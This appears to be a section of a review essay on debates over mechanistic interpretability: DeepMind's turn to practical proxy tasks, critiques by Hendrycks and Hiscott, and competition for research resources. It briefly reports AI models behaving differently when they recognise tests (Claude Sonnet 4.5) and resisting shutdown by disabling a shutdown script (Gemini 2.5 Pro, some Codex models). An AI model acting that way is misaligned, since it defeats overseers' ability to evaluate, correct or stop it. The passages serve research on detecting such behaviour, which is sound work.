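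Some questions about definitions are philosophical. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that philosophers work continuously with interpretability researchers to clarify concepts, refine methods and judge what is at stake. Earlier sections give this proposal some support. Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm depends on what counts as an algorithm, and more measurements of the networks can't settle that. Philosophers of science have long studied how one system can have several correct explanations at different levels of detail. Clearer concepts can help researchers decide what to test, but researchers still need experiments to find which neurons carry out a behaviour.

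### Progress on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up that goal and turned to problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, turns out well. For each project, the team picks a longer-term goal and then a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. The audit of a model with a hidden objective, described in the last section, is one such task.

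The post's main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that attempts at complete reverse-engineering had contributed almost nothing to this result. Sparse autoencoders didn't beat the simple subtraction.

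The example also shows how a proxy can be misleading. If the subtracted direction contains concepts related to misbehaviour, the edit could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this happened here but says researchers should check for it.

Nanda's best argument is that researchers can fool themselves about their progress. His team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but he thinks the team learned little from this because nobody knew how much a better score mattered. The team learned much more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they performed worse than simpler methods except when the aim was to find something unexpected.

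The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team had its answer and stopped there, but another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction.

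The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working and drops it if there are no promising signs. Critics worry about what such a programme would leave out. Bau (2025) responded to the proposal at a workshop with *In Defense of Curiosity*. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* summarises this response as a case for research driven by curiosity, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked whether Newton or Darwin could have planned their work around its eventual effects.

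Yogesh (2026) raises a narrower problem in a personal blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Methods that examine a model's internals take more resources to use than methods that only read its output, but both are judged by the same scores. Researchers may keep whichever method scores best and stop asking whether they have understood anything.

The DeepMind team has a partial answer, because a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can predict the effect of an intervention and then try it. The team also agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. Its post describes Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, as a counterexample to strict reliance on proxy tasks. The group explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually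 successful but doubts that many others could work the same way.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of understanding networks completely against claims that it is dead, citing progress towards simpler circuits that are rigorously faithful. The best argument for this view is that a true account of a network's mechanism should make it much easier to understand what the network is doing in situations nobody planned for. The work with proofs has shown that such accounts are possible for small networks, but there is little evidence yet that they will become practical for large ones.

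### Doubts about the mechanistic aim

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott, argues that mechanistic interpretability is probably the wrong goal. Large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule. A person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and around a billion times smaller than the terabytes of weights in an advanced model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect such a short explanation to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that if it did capture the model, engineers could probably have built something far simpler instead.

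Modular addition fits that last point rather well, because researchers found a short formula for the network and addition doesn't require a neural network. But most interpretability research tries to explain one behaviour at a time, not a whole model. An explanation of how a model detects a repeated phrase can be short and useful even if the rest of the model is still not understood.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that more than a decade of work has produced regular excitement and almost no returns. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found components involved in one task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

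Some of their other evidence is weaker. They use Guided BackProp's failure on random networks to suggest that it explains nothing, although Yona and Greenfeld had shown that the result depends on the task. Saliency maps score inputs and aren't meant to reveal mechanisms, so their failures are poor evidence against mechanistic research. The commentary also predates the work on Sonnet 4.5, which had a clear practical benefit. But that work used a broad direction in the activations instead of a detailed circuit, and using broad directions is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

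Their alternative is representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns spread across many neurons, such as a pattern for honesty. They report uses such as making models more honest and removing dangerous knowledge. But a single pattern for honesty is also a compressed description that could miss unusual cases. In *AxBench*, prompting steered models much better than directions extracted from activations did. Results about these broader patterns still need to be compared with null models and simple baselines.

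### Is the gap normal for a young field?

Several researchers, including some who want reform, are less alarmed. Srinivas attributes some of the problems to the growing pains of a new field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that today's models have existed in roughly their present form for only about five years. Simon and colleagues note that engineers built steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, and that the engines helped motivate the theory.

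In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts says he has seen his field change enough to be wary of dismissing a whole area, and he prefers to judge one claim at a time. He does not support interpretability research uncritically, as his later criticism of Cammarata's essay shows.

The field's youth can explain its missing theorems better than its missing controls. Comparing a method with a random network or a simple probe doesn't require a mature theory, and researchers knew about both tests well before sparse autoencoders became popular. Age doesn't guarantee good practice. Psychology was more than a century old when its replication crisis exposed many false findings, and psychologists responded by using larger samples and registering their plans before collecting data. Interpretability researchers could adopt similar reforms without waiting for the field to mature.

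### Competition for time and money

Most of these proposals are compatible in principle. DeepMind's team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious reverse-engineering if the method demonstrably worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues, like the DeepMind team, want explanations to serve real tasks. The proposals conflict when someone has to decide what a particular researcher should do this year.

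The proposals conflict over which models to study. DeepMind's team doesn't recommend toy models or GPT-2 small as starting points for exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced models, and it holds projects that use them to a higher standard of justification. Yet exact proofs and exhaustive searches are possible only on small networks, and learning mechanics also relies on simplified ones. A funder who applied DeepMind's standard to every project would reject much of the work needed to learn when a method can be trusted, but funding only work on small networks would reveal little about models that use tools and reason for hours.

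Researchers also disagree about new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues would give them lower priority for now. DeepMind's team considers better methods a high priority if researchers start from a worthwhile task and have already found that standard methods fail on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes that reviewers give more credit for applications, while Moshkovitz and colleagues want credit for formulating problems and designing evaluations as well. Both changes would leave less room at conferences for papers whose only contribution is a new technique.

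The choice between quick experiments and general theory depends largely on how soon dangerous AI might arrive and what it will look like. DeepMind's team thinks AGI may come fairly soon and that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. On those assumptions, quick experiments on the newest models are a sensible use of scarce researchers. General theory would be worth more if researchers had several decades or if future systems worked very differently. The team accepts that foundational science looks more reasonable under those conditions, but doubts that anyone can tell in advance which findings will transfer.

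The proposals don't all compete for the same resources. A complexity theorist needs time but hardly any computing power, while tests on the largest models need access that few people outside the companies have. Hendrycks and Hiscott want less money for mechanistic interpretability overall. DeepMind's team only wants more of the field's current researchers to move towards practical tasks, because it believes that most of them prefer curiosity-driven basic science. The team says it is hard to tell how many are still attempting complete reverse-engineering, so its advice about what additional researchers should work on rests partly on an impression.
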